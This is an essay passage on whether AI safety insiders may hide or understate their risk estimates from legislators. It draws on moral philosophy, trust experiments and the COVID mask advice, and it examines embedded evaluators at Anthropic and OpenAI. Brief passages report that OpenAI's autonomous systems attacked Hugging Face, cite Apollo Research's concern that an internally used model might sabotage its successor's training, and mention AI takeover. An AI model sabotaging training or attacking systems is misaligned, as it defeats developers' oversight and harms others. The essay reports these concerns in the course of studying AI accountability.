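| 0.5% (imaginary) | 22% | 92% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes, FBI) | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes, PRISM) | 0.02% | 0.2% |

At either of these rates, a hundred people could keep a secret well enough to stay under the 25% limit. But Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing would have come out even if the conspirators were extremely discreet, so he chose numbers that made people look good at keeping secrets. He counted all 30,000 NSA staff as knowing about PRISM, though he thought the real number was probably much lower. If only 300 had known, the rate per person would be a hundred times higher. The rate also depends on the start date. For the FBI case, he counted from 1992, when a chemist began writing hundreds of letters of complaint to his superiors.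 Counting from 1932, when the laboratory opened, would have cut the rate by more than a factor of ten.

Grimes acknowledges one bias in the other direction. He could study only secrets that came out, and the people keeping those still hidden might be more discreet. He thinks his other choices more than make up for this, but three cases are too few to be sure.

For AI, the larger problem is that his rates cover only leaks by the people who keep the secret. A lawsuit put Brockman's private notes in front of a jury. OpenAI published Sutskever's 2016 email eight years later because it helped the company in a dispute with one of the recipients. Researchers move between rival laboratories and may later testify about their old colleagues, as Murati and Sutskever did. And if Christiano is right that unsophisticated intruders have got into the systems of two leading laboratories, their staff shouldn't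 count on any written message staying private.

### When the insider is wrong

The calculation so far is based on the assumption that the lie would help if nobody found out. Suppose the insider has an 80% chance of being right about that, and that if he is wrong, keeping the secret raises the risk by 0.01 points. On average, a kept secret then cuts the risk by only 0.006 points, and concealment reduces the risk overall only if the chance of exposure is below about 17%. The ten-person secret, with its 22% chance of exposure, now leads to about 160,000 additional expected deaths.

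The insider could be wrong about how dangerous AI is, which policy would make it safer, or what the legislator will do with what he hears. Secrecy makes these mistakes harder to catch. A legislator who knows the insider's estimate can ask another expert about it, and colleagues who know his reasons can look for flaws in them. He loses these checks if he hides his estimate and reasons, and the better he hides them, the longer a mistake will last. So he can't treat his chance of being wrong as independent of the secrecy.

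Other advisers may be making the same calculation. If ten advisers each keep a separate secret, each believing that a 5% chance of exposure is low enough, the chance that at least one secret comes out is about 40%. If legislators then distrust all ten, along with colleagues who never hid anything, each adviser has badly underestimated the chance of a scandal that hurts him. An adviser who cares about total consequences would have to count the harm his exposure would do to everyone else's credibility, as well as the harm theirs would do to his.

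### What a discovered lie costs

The 0.03 points stood for the damage exposure does to trust. Psychologists have measured such damage, though in experiments with only a few dollars at stake. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a game with a partner whose moves were scripted. In each round the player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Money passed on tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Before the first two rounds, half of the players also received written messages in which the partner promised to return $12.

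The lies worked at first. In the second round, players who had received the false promises were 35 percentage points more likely to pass the money than players who had received no messages. Once the partner began to behave well, the players he had not lied to came to trust him again, but those he had lied to did so much less. By the sixth round, they were 36 points less likely to pass the money. Schweitzer and his colleagues fitted a curve to the players' choices and estimated that lying lowered the chance of passing by 37 points in the long run.

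Some partners also promised, before the third round, to return $9 in every round from then on. This raised the share of players who passed the money in the third round by 58 percentage points among those who had heard no lies, but by only about 7 points among those who had been lied to. Players who had been lied to never fully recovered their trust, even if the partner both promised and apologised.

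All the players saw their partner behave equally badly, whether or not they had passed him any money, and the lasting harm came from the false statement that accompanied his behavior. If the same holds for AI, a legislator may come to trust an adviser again after discovering that she withheld her risk estimate, but may not if he discovers that she gave him a false one. The comparison is loose because the partner in the game lied to take the player's money, whereas a well-meaning adviser can hope that people will forgive her once they know her motive.

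*Prosocial Lies*, by Levine and Schweitzer, finds that when someone lies to help the listener, people become more willing to rely on the liar's goodwill but less willing to rely on his word. That loss of trust in his word is especially harmful to an AI safety insider, because legislators consult AI specialists to get accurate information that they can't easily check themselves.

Forgiveness also depends on whether the listener agrees that the lie helped. Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018), in *Paternalistic lies*, ran seven studies with 2,260 participants to compare lies that obviously benefit the listener with "paternalistic" lies, which benefit the listener only if the liar has guessed their interests correctly. Lupoli (2018) describes the experiments in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*. In the first, 192 people each received a message, supposedly from another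 participant, saying whether a coin had landed heads or tails. They then learned whether the message was true, and that a false one would lead them to a different prize.

When the lie won listeners two lottery tickets instead of one, they rated the liar's moral character at 4.54 out of 7, slightly above the 3.99 they gave an honest sender. In the paternalistic version, the lie moved them from one gamble to another that people on average liked just as much, such as from an even chance of $1 to a one-in-four chance of $2.25, and the liar scored 3.62 to the honest sender's 4.94. In a later study, people said in advance which prize they preferred, and even those who got it were less satisfied with it if it came through a lie.

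In the fifth study, some senders explained that they were just trying to get the listener the outcome they thought he'd want. Liars who did this got slightly higher character ratings than liars who didn't, 4.74 against 4.31. But listeners who could take money from the sender's possible $10 bonus took just as much from liars who explained themselves as from those who didn't. On average, listeners took $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest senders.

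Most people who discovered that an AI insider had lied to them would probably treat the lie as paternalistic, though the insider may think it obviously beneficial because nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction. A legislator could see that the lie helped him only if he accepted the insider's views about how large the danger is and which policy reduces it, which the insider did not trust him to weigh. The benefit is much easier to see in the experiments, where a listener who prefers two tickets to one knows at once that the lie helped him. The experiments can't be used to estimate the 0.03, because the sums were tiny, the players were strangers and the liars gained nothing, but they do suggest that it stays above zero even when the liar has good motives.

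Exposure damages an insider's credibility much less if he has already said that he is withholding something. A thief who obtained the cryptographic methods that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding could do a great deal of damage with them, but the theft would not expose any deception, because the companies announced that they were withholding them.

### Whether people panic

This would matter less if the truth did more harm than a discovered lie, as some officials fear. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) quotes a dictionary that defines panic as an "excessive feeling of alarm or fear" that leads people into extravagant or unwise efforts. By this definition, people can be frightened without panicking. A senator who loses sleep after hearing of a 20% chance of extinction is reacting reasonably if the estimate is sound.

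According to *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident*, a paper on how to treat crowds exposed to dangerous substances, more than fifty years of research shows that panic is very rare in emergencies and that people are much more likely to help one another. Clarke cites a construction worker who escaped from the 34th floor of the World Trade Center in the 2001 attack and remembered "a mass panic" on the stairs, which Clarke calls a common tale about disasters. The decontamination paper adds that when officials say too little because they expect panic, they may cause the disorder they fear. In small incidents, people have refused to go through decontamination because nobody explained why they needed it.

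People still believe that the public panics in emergencies. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* gives the example of event stewards who use code words for fire so that the crowd won't understand. Disaster researchers use the term "elite panic" for authorities' fear that the public will react chaotically. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, a review of research on emergency workers and officials, reports that this fear leads authorities to delay warnings and hide how bad a disaster is.

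Not everyone agrees that panic is so rare. *The manifestation and causes of public panic* describes a growing panic in China in the first weeks of COVID-19, when people feared anyone from Wuhan as a possible carrier. But the government was also slow to release accurate information, so the episode is poor evidence that telling people less would have kept them calm.

An insider who hides his estimate because he expects mass panic therefore has little evidence for that expectation. Disaster research provides much less evidence about the other fears in this debate. The careful speakers in Washington mostly expected ridicule rather than panic. Others believe that warnings about powerful AI fed the race to build it, and an investor or rival government that responds to a warning by spending more on AI isn't panicking. Each may be acting sensibly in its own interest while making everybody less safe,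 as depositors do when they rush to empty a failing bank. The research on fire drills and chemical spills also concerns immediate, visible danger, whereas most people learn about the danger from AI by reading about it over months or years.

### What candour costs

Vaccines come closer to the AI case, because officials have to talk about an uncertain risk to people who will decide for themselves. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes that compared vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine with plain descriptions of its good or bad features. Plain descriptions of bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust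 and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

So an official who needed people to accept a vaccine that week had a reason to avoid candour. Petersen argues that officials should be candid anyway. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, he says that people who hesitate over an honest account have reasons that officials can answer, and that trust will matter again at the next revaccination or health crisis. His argument is reasonable, but the experiments measured people's attitudes soon after they read a message, so they did not test whether trust would last until the next crisis.

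Other evidence supports this. In a randomised trial from April 2021, summarised by Harvard School of Public Health, British adults read either a message meant to persuade them to get vaccinated or one that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. Readers overall trusted the balanced message no less, and those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine trusted it slightly more. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that the way scientists and politicians had talked about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that key information was missing. The survey is weaker evidence than the trial, because people who already distrust vaccines may blame officials for a doubt they would have had anyway.

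An AI adviser who wants a modest law passed is in a similar position to the official. If she says that she fears extinction, she may lose some votes now but gain credibility that she will need later. The vaccine results suggest that vague reassurance would win her neither the votes nor the credibility. They are weaker evidence about an adviser who gives a vivid, sincere warning about bioweapons but leaves out the AI takeover she fears more, since that message is not vague. Health authorities also have a reputation that most people know something about, whereas many legislators have never heard of the AI researcher in front of them.

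Another reason for keeping quiet about extinction is the worry, common among critics of AI safety, that talking about it distracts from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, others read about present harms such as bias or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about survival raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

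The alarming headlines did not consistently make people care less about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group, people remained more convinced that AI would cause everyday harms than that it would end in catastrophe. We can't infer the effect of years of warnings from five headlines read in one sitting, and a politician with a crowded agenda may be easier to distract than a survey participant. Still, an insider who stays silent about extinction to avoid distracting people from other problems is probably giving up a small but real effect on public opinion to prevent a harm that may not exist.

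### Masks in 2020

Concealment is harder to assess in real cases than in experiments, because people disagree afterwards about whether anyone lied. One example is the advice American officials gave about face masks early in the pandemic, which many people now cite as a noble lie. On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying they were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public and that health workers needed them. A week later Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious diseases, said on television that there was no reason for people to walk around wearing a mask. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that everyone cover their faces in public. When an interviewer asked Fauci that June why officials had not said so earlier, he cited the shortage of masks for hospitals.

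Critics took this as an admission that officials had known masks worked and had denied it to save them for doctors and nurses. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had already argued in the New York Times in March that the advice was contradictory and would damage trust, because people would wonder why masks protected nurses but nobody else.

The officials have a serious defence. In February 2020 there was little good evidence that masks protected healthy people going about their day, and studies of influenza had not settled the question. Scientists did not yet know how often people without symptoms spread the virus, and officials cited new findings about this as their reason for changing the advice in April. A trained nurse who spends hours beside infected patients may benefit much more from a mask than a shopper does. Later randomised trials of masks among the general public had modest or inconclusive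 results. The shortage was not a secret either, since Adams mentioned it in the same message and Fauci in the same interview.

By the standard definition, Adams lied only if he believed that masks would protect the public, and nobody has shown that he did. The better criticism is that he said masks did not work when he should have said nobody knew, which may have misled people as badly as a lie would have. It is also hard to say whether the advice achieved its purpose. Some people presumably left masks for the hospitals, but it may also have convinced others that masks were worth hoarding. Americans' trust in health officials later fell for so many reasons that nobody can isolate how much the mask advice contributed.

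Adams could have asked people to leave masks for hospitals, explaining that hospitals were running out and that nobody knew whether masks protected shoppers. Fewer people might have listened, as the vaccine experiments suggest. But he could have repeated this message in April without embarrassment, and no later interview could have shown it to be deceptive.

The officials lost credibility when they changed their advice, without any leak exposing them, and would probably have lost some even if they had sincerely changed their minds. AI insiders can expect to change their minds often because the technology moves so fast. Someone who told legislators in 2023 that there was nothing much to fear, and in 2026 warns them of an AI takeover, will find it hard to prove that he wasn't hiding something the first time. Christiano is better placed because anyone who suspects him of hiding his fears can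 compare what he says now with what he wrote publicly in 2023.

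## Which of the old objections apply to AI insiders

An AI insider's concealment fails even by his own standard if he misjudges the person he is hiding something from or if the secret comes out. Kant, Williams and Cholbi would object to it even if it worked. But they were writing about rulers and moral theories, and a researcher who keeps a forecast to himself governs nobody and may hold ordinary moral views. Whether their objections apply to him depends on how much he has in common with Plato's rulers and Sidgwick's utilitarian.

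### One report in two versions

No one in the spring 2026 dispute over candour produced a document in which an insider rated the danger higher in private than in public. A report that Anthropic published that August comes close. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company wrote in the published version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read both versions. It calculated from figures in the private one that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

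The figure matters because Christiano and others expect AI abilities to climb very fast once AI does most of the work of improving AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

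Anthropic did not lie. Its public wording matched its central estimate, and in September Amodei named the speed-up as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. But the company left out its own doubt, so readers would have thought it more certain than it was.

METR's review of the report was part of a larger study, for which Anthropic gave the evaluators wide access to internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is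 open secrecy, because anyone who reads the assessment can see that something is missing.

### Six points of comparison

| Case | Claims better judgement? | Aims to benefit those who don't know? | What stays hidden | Hides the secrecy too? | For how long | Can those affected object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plato's founding tale | Yes, after decades of tests | Yes | The city's real origin | Yes | For good | No |
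| Plato's lottery | Yes, after decades of tests | Yes, as the rulers see it | How the rulers pair couples | Yes | For good | No |
| Sidgwick's utilitarian | Yes, on his own say-so | Yes | A moral standard | Yes | Until everyone is an enlightened utilitarian | No |
| Sutskever's email | Yes | Partly; it also helped hiring | An aim | Partly | Until AI came closer | Recruits could leave, once they knew |
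| Brockman's notes | No | No | Perhaps an aim | Yes | Unclear | Musk could, and sued too late |
| Altman and the safety board, if Murati is right | Unclear | No sign of it | A fact about a safety check | Yes | Unclear | Only after finding out |
| Musk and the pause letter | No | No sign of it | A business interest | Yes | Until he announced xAI | Only after finding out |
| Effective altruism's two faces | Yes | Yes | An aim | No, anyone could look it up | Until newcomers got involved | Yes, by leaving |
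| Careful speakers in Washington and, allegedly, around Open Philanthropy | Yes, about AI and about officials | Yes | A risk belief | Usually | Until opinion shifts | Not to what they haven't heard |
| Emphasis by Anthropic's leaders | Yes | Yes, and the company | How soon and how severe the danger might be | Partly | Unclear | Partly; the warnings are public |
| MIRI's research | Yes | Yes | Technical results | No | Until someone chose to release them | Donors could stop giving |
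| Cryptographic findings | Yes | Yes | Algorithms and methods | No | No date given | Yes, without the details |
| Evidence behind METR's assessment | Yes | Partly; it is also commercially valuable | Evidence about a risk | No | No date given | They can ask, and Anthropic can refuse |

Brockman, Altman and Musk have little in common with Plato's rulers. If the accusations against them are true, they hid things from a donor, a colleague or the public for reasons that had little to do with helping those people. Anyone who thinks ordinary dishonesty is wrong can judge them without a theory of secret morality.

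The insiders who do claim to act for other people's benefit also claim to judge better than those people. Plato's rulers earned that claim through decades of tests, while Sidgwick's utilitarian makes it without any. A careful adviser in Washington is somewhere between them. Outsiders can check from his publications or past jobs that he understands AI, but these are not evidence for his other claim, that he knows how a senator will react to a frightening number.

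Most of the AI secrets seem milder than Plato's because they were meant to be temporary, but a temporary secret can still last through the only period in which it matters. If Christiano is right that an AI takeover could happen within three years, an adviser who waits five years for the public to be ready may speak too late.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An insider who stays silent about a danger differs from Plato's rulers, who tell people a reassuring story. The farmer who believes that a god put bronze in his soul has a reason to work at his trade and care for his fellow citizens. A senator who hears nothing about an AI takeover gets no such guidance, and if the danger is real, he has been given no reason to prepare for it. An insider comes closer to Plato's rulers when he claims more than he believes, for instance by implying that his company has the technical problem under control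 when he doubts it.

Sidgwick's secret is a moral theory, while the AI adviser's is a forecast. People can compare a forecast with what happens and get other forecasts in the meantime, but they can't test utilitarianism against events. Since 2023, many well-known researchers have said publicly that AI might kill everyone, so an adviser can't keep the idea from a senator and can only hide that he shares it. That makes his secret much smaller than Sidgwick's, though a senator who has heard the idea from campaigners may dismiss it because the specialist advising him never mentions it.

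Plato's rulers own nothing beyond necessities, and anyone may walk into their storerooms. Many leaders and staff of AI companies hold shares in the companies whose dangers they describe. Those shares could lose much of their value if a government halted the research, so an insider who sincerely thinks the public should hear less about the danger also has a financial interest in that opinion, and outsiders can't tell whether the opinion or the interest came first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) applies Plato's precaution to the people who check the company's work, saying that they should hold no equity in it. Advisers at nonprofits seldom own such shares, but their grants and careers depend on a reputation for good sense, which careful speech protects.

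A private adviser also lacks the power of a government. He cannot make a senator vote for anything, whereas Plato's rulers can take a farmer's son away. The leaders of the largest AI companies don't govern anyone either, but their decisions may expose billions of people to a risk those people never accepted. Some objections to secretive rulers therefore apply better to these leaders than to the adviser.

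### Hidden aims

Suppose a campaigner asks for a law requiring AI companies to report their safety tests, mainly as a first step towards halting the most advanced research. Under Kant's test, she should imagine announcing that aim. If she did, legislators who oppose a halt would fight the reporting law too. On Luban's version of the test, their opposition counts against her only if they have a morally good reason for it, and they may well have one. For example, a patient who hopes AI will help find a treatment for his disease would lose something in a halt, and his representative ought to speak up for him.

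So she fails the test unless legislators already assume that campaigners want more than they ask for, in which case they would learn nothing from an announcement. MacAskill openly described how newcomers to effective altruism shifted their concern from poverty to extinction. The movement kept attracting newcomers, so publicity evidently didn't defeat the strategy.

The other objections apply less strongly to the campaigner. Williams complained that the governor manages people's beliefs, but legislators can see what the reporting law requires and what it would cost, and can pass it for their own reasons. The campaigner cannot get a halt without returning to ask for it. Cholbi would want her to find out whether patients and workers could accept the burdens of a halt, and she can still do that before she proposes one. Hooker would look for a rule the public could accept, and the public already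 seems to accept one that lets campaigners keep their ultimate hopes to themselves, provided they don't deny them when asked.

The researchers who joined OpenAI in 2016 had no such second vote. They accepted lower pay when they joined, and any who did so for the sake of open science had already given up the money by the time they learned that Sutskever expected the openness to end. He could not know whether they would have thought the sacrifice worthwhile, because nobody had asked them about his plan. Cholbi's objection therefore applies more to his hidden aim than to the campaigner's, though the recruits lost only some salary and could find another job.

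### Understated risk beliefs

An adviser who fears an AI takeover and talks to senators only about bioweapons is harder to defend. His maxim is to describe the danger as smaller than he thinks it is, so that officials will keep listening to him. If he announced that, they would stop relying on him, with good reason, since they answer to voters for how they use his advice. The Google DeepMind researcher who defended saying less in interviews did announce his maxim, but mostly to other insiders, so the announcement gave little protection to the people who hear the interviews.

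Rawls's condition covers principles of justice, not forecasts, but one of his reasons for it is relevant here. He thought people should understand the justification for the rules they live under. If legislators pass a law to stop bioterrorists while its drafters want it to prevent an AI takeover, citizens will judge the law by whether it stops bioterrorists. They won't notice if it fails to serve the drafters' purpose, and they may repeal it if the threat of bioterrorism recedes.

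The adviser's attitude resembles the one Williams criticised. When a senator asks how bad things could get, the adviser thinks about how the answer will affect his own standing and the next bill, and treats the senator's wish to know the truth as something to manage. Unlike the governor's subjects, the senator can ask someone else, but this doesn't protect him if everyone he might ask shades the answer in the same direction. Leahy and Gabe complained of roughly this when politicians told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them.

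On Hooker's approach, much depends on whether the senator asks. Most people could accept a rule that a company's staff don't give personal forecasts, because everyone would know not to infer anything from their silence. They would be unlikely to accept a rule that lets specialists play down a danger when asked about it directly, just as they would be unlikely to accept one for engineers who inspect bridges.

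Cholbi's objection is the most serious. He argued that nobody can know whether a burden is justified without hearing from the people who bear it. The burden here is a risk of being killed or of losing control over the future, and outsiders bear it without knowing how large insiders think it is. Plato's farmer knows what his place in the city is like and could complain about it, but people can't complain about a risk nobody has told them about, and an insider may mistake their silence for consent.

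Cholbi's argument needs some adjustment to fit AI, because it relied partly on experiences, such as parenthood, that only those who have had them fully understand. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so outsiders know no more than insiders about what it would be like. But they know what they would be risking and what they hope to gain. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a 5% chance of catastrophe in return for much faster medical research, while her healthy sister, who has small children, might refuse 1%. An AI researcher can't work out either sister's answer from what he knows about AI.

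The risk comes from the companies that build the systems, not from the adviser's silence, so Cholbi's objection applies to their leaders before it applies to the adviser. A leader who thinks that the benefits of AI justify a 25% chance of things going very badly has weighed other people's lives against those benefits without asking them. If he states the number, as Amodei did, they can at least object. The adviser's silence does harm later, because senators who don't know what the specialists fear have less reason to question the companies.

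Cholbi also discusses some complaints that he thinks a defender of secret morality can answer, including that it is unfair to hold people to a standard they were not allowed to learn. The defender can reply that he won't blame anyone who followed the ordinary rules. An adviser could likewise excuse a senator who votes down a safety bill after hearing only about bioweapons. But excusing the senator would not protect him or the public from any harm the bill might have prevented.

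Critics also complain that a secret theory gives no guidance to people who don't know it. Cholbi replies for the defender that ordinary rules against lying and harming others can stand in for the theory, and will lead people to the right act more reliably than the theory would. A warning about bioweapons can stand in for a warning about a takeover in the same way if both dangers call for the same laws, but often they don't. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. A model might, for example, sabotage the training of its successor. A senator worried about terrorists will want companies to test their models before releasing them to the public, but by then this kind of sabotage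 may already have happened.

### Secrets that everyone knows about

Most of these objections fail against the two companies that found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography. They announced that they were withholding the algorithms and methods, and this did not defeat the policy, so they pass Kant's test. They are not managing anyone's moral beliefs. The public could easily accept a rule that people who discover a dangerous flaw should tell those who can fix it before they tell everyone else. Cholbi's objection also has little force here, because the people at risk know that the weakness exists and which standards are safe, and they can protest if the companies or governments move too slowly.

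The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment is a harder case. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to the company about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not show the committee the information because it was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

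The refusal was open, but as Kant saw, openness proves little when nobody can resist the person keeping the secret. A company that can turn down a parliamentary committee in writing is partly in that position.

Outsiders also need the redacted evidence more than they need the cryptographic methods. A bank can replace its cryptography without knowing how the attack works, but a committee judging how fast Anthropic is approaching AI that improves itself needs the evidence, some of which may be exactly what would help a rival. Cholbi's objection therefore still applies after the announcement, though with less force. People know that the company is withholding something and roughly what it concerns, but they cannot weigh the risk for themselves.

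### Simply accepting the objections

A consequentialist insider can, without contradicting herself, admit that misleading a senator is manipulative and paternalistic and still do it if she thinks it lowers the chance of extinction by enough. De Lazari-Radek and Singer took a similar position on their surgeon.

This position is easier for a philosopher to hold than for an adviser. A moral theory can be true even if nobody should apply it, but AI safety, like effective altruism as Sebo describes it, is a practical project. It succeeds only if legislators, companies and recruits believe what its specialists tell them. Sebo also describes effective altruism as an attempt to do the most good without violating rights or otherwise acting wrongly, so an effective altruist who admits that she is wronging the senator has broken one of the project's conditions.

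She might also be mistaken about morality. Sebo notes that MacAskill and Toby Ord, often credited as founders of the movement, want people to allow for doubt about which moral theory is true. Suppose she is 70% confident in consequentialism and 30% confident that misleading people about threats to their lives is seriously wrong. That 30% might not stop her if she were sure the lie would save hundreds of thousands of lives, but the truth might have reduced the risk by more than the lie did, and nobody can measure the difference. When she can't tell which choice has better consequences, a 30% chance of committing a serious wrong is a good reason to tell the truth.

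Then she has to decide whether to tell anyone that she has accepted the objections. If she does, every senator she meets will wonder whether she is misleading him. If she doesn't, she will be keeping a secret much like Sidgwick's, a doctrine about when to deceive people that she must hide from those she might deceive. Singer could admit his softened standard on a podcast without much harm, because donors don't depend on him for facts they can't check.

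Above all, she can't dismiss Cholbi's objection as she can the others, such as the charge of paternalism, because she can hardly deny that it matters whether she is right about the consequences. If she has never learned what the people at risk would accept, she is guessing about something that, by her own standard, she should find out.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders check what they can't or won't publish. Open secrecy still requires someone to see the secrets without answering to the people who keep them, and this kind of arrangement could help with that.

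Anthropic announced in October that it was giving a team from METR employee-like access, explaining that it could not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company can't veto their reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that, under older terms, Anthropic could block the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither.

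METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic in public. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. The evaluators agreed with the conclusion, mostly because of evidence that had appeared since, but said Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. They also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The public knows only through METR that Anthropic's private estimate of its speed-up was less certain than the published one.

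OpenAI offered less. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors may ask to speak to more of its staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

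The assessors have published their terms, so readers can see where the terms are weak. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce says it will spend six unpaid weeks studying OpenAI's alignment tests, and that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and may request redactions. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo Research is right, some of the worst dangers may come from those models. The full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, on which Christiano sits.

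Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and their work covers internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo calls the right to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

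That right keeps the secrets shallow, because readers learn that the company has withheld something and how much it matters. It would have helped the senators who talked to careful advisers, since none of those advisers noted which of their fears they had left out.

The evaluators' independence is harder to establish. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to decline the audit. He wrote this before METR published its November findings, which were not especially comfortable for Anthropic, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

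Money raises the same problem. Anthropic also uses evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays them but says pooled or government funding would be better. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this sort of work over five years, which gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

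*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy and now evaluates companies with METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but could form their own views on the difficult scientific judgements and tell good evaluators from friendly ones. She adds that scientists outside the companies would weigh safety and speed differently, because a loss of control would harm them too but they would gain much less from going faster.

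Her argument is close to Cholbi's, since both want the people who carry the risk to see the evidence about it. It also shows how much the public loses through Anthropic's redactions. An evaluator who publishes only a verdict asks the public to trust the judgement of a small group of specialists, as the insiders did. The public is still better off with a verdict from METR, because METR's staff gain much less than Anthropic's from a reassuring answer.

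But METR can only estimate how large the risk is. A team of six evaluators has no more authority than the company to decide whether people should have to bear it. Legislators do have some authority to decide that, but Anthropic turned them down. Governments learned of the cryptographic weaknesses in confidence, and a parliamentary committee could read the evidence on AI research the same way if it could satisfy the company, or a court, that it would keep the secret.
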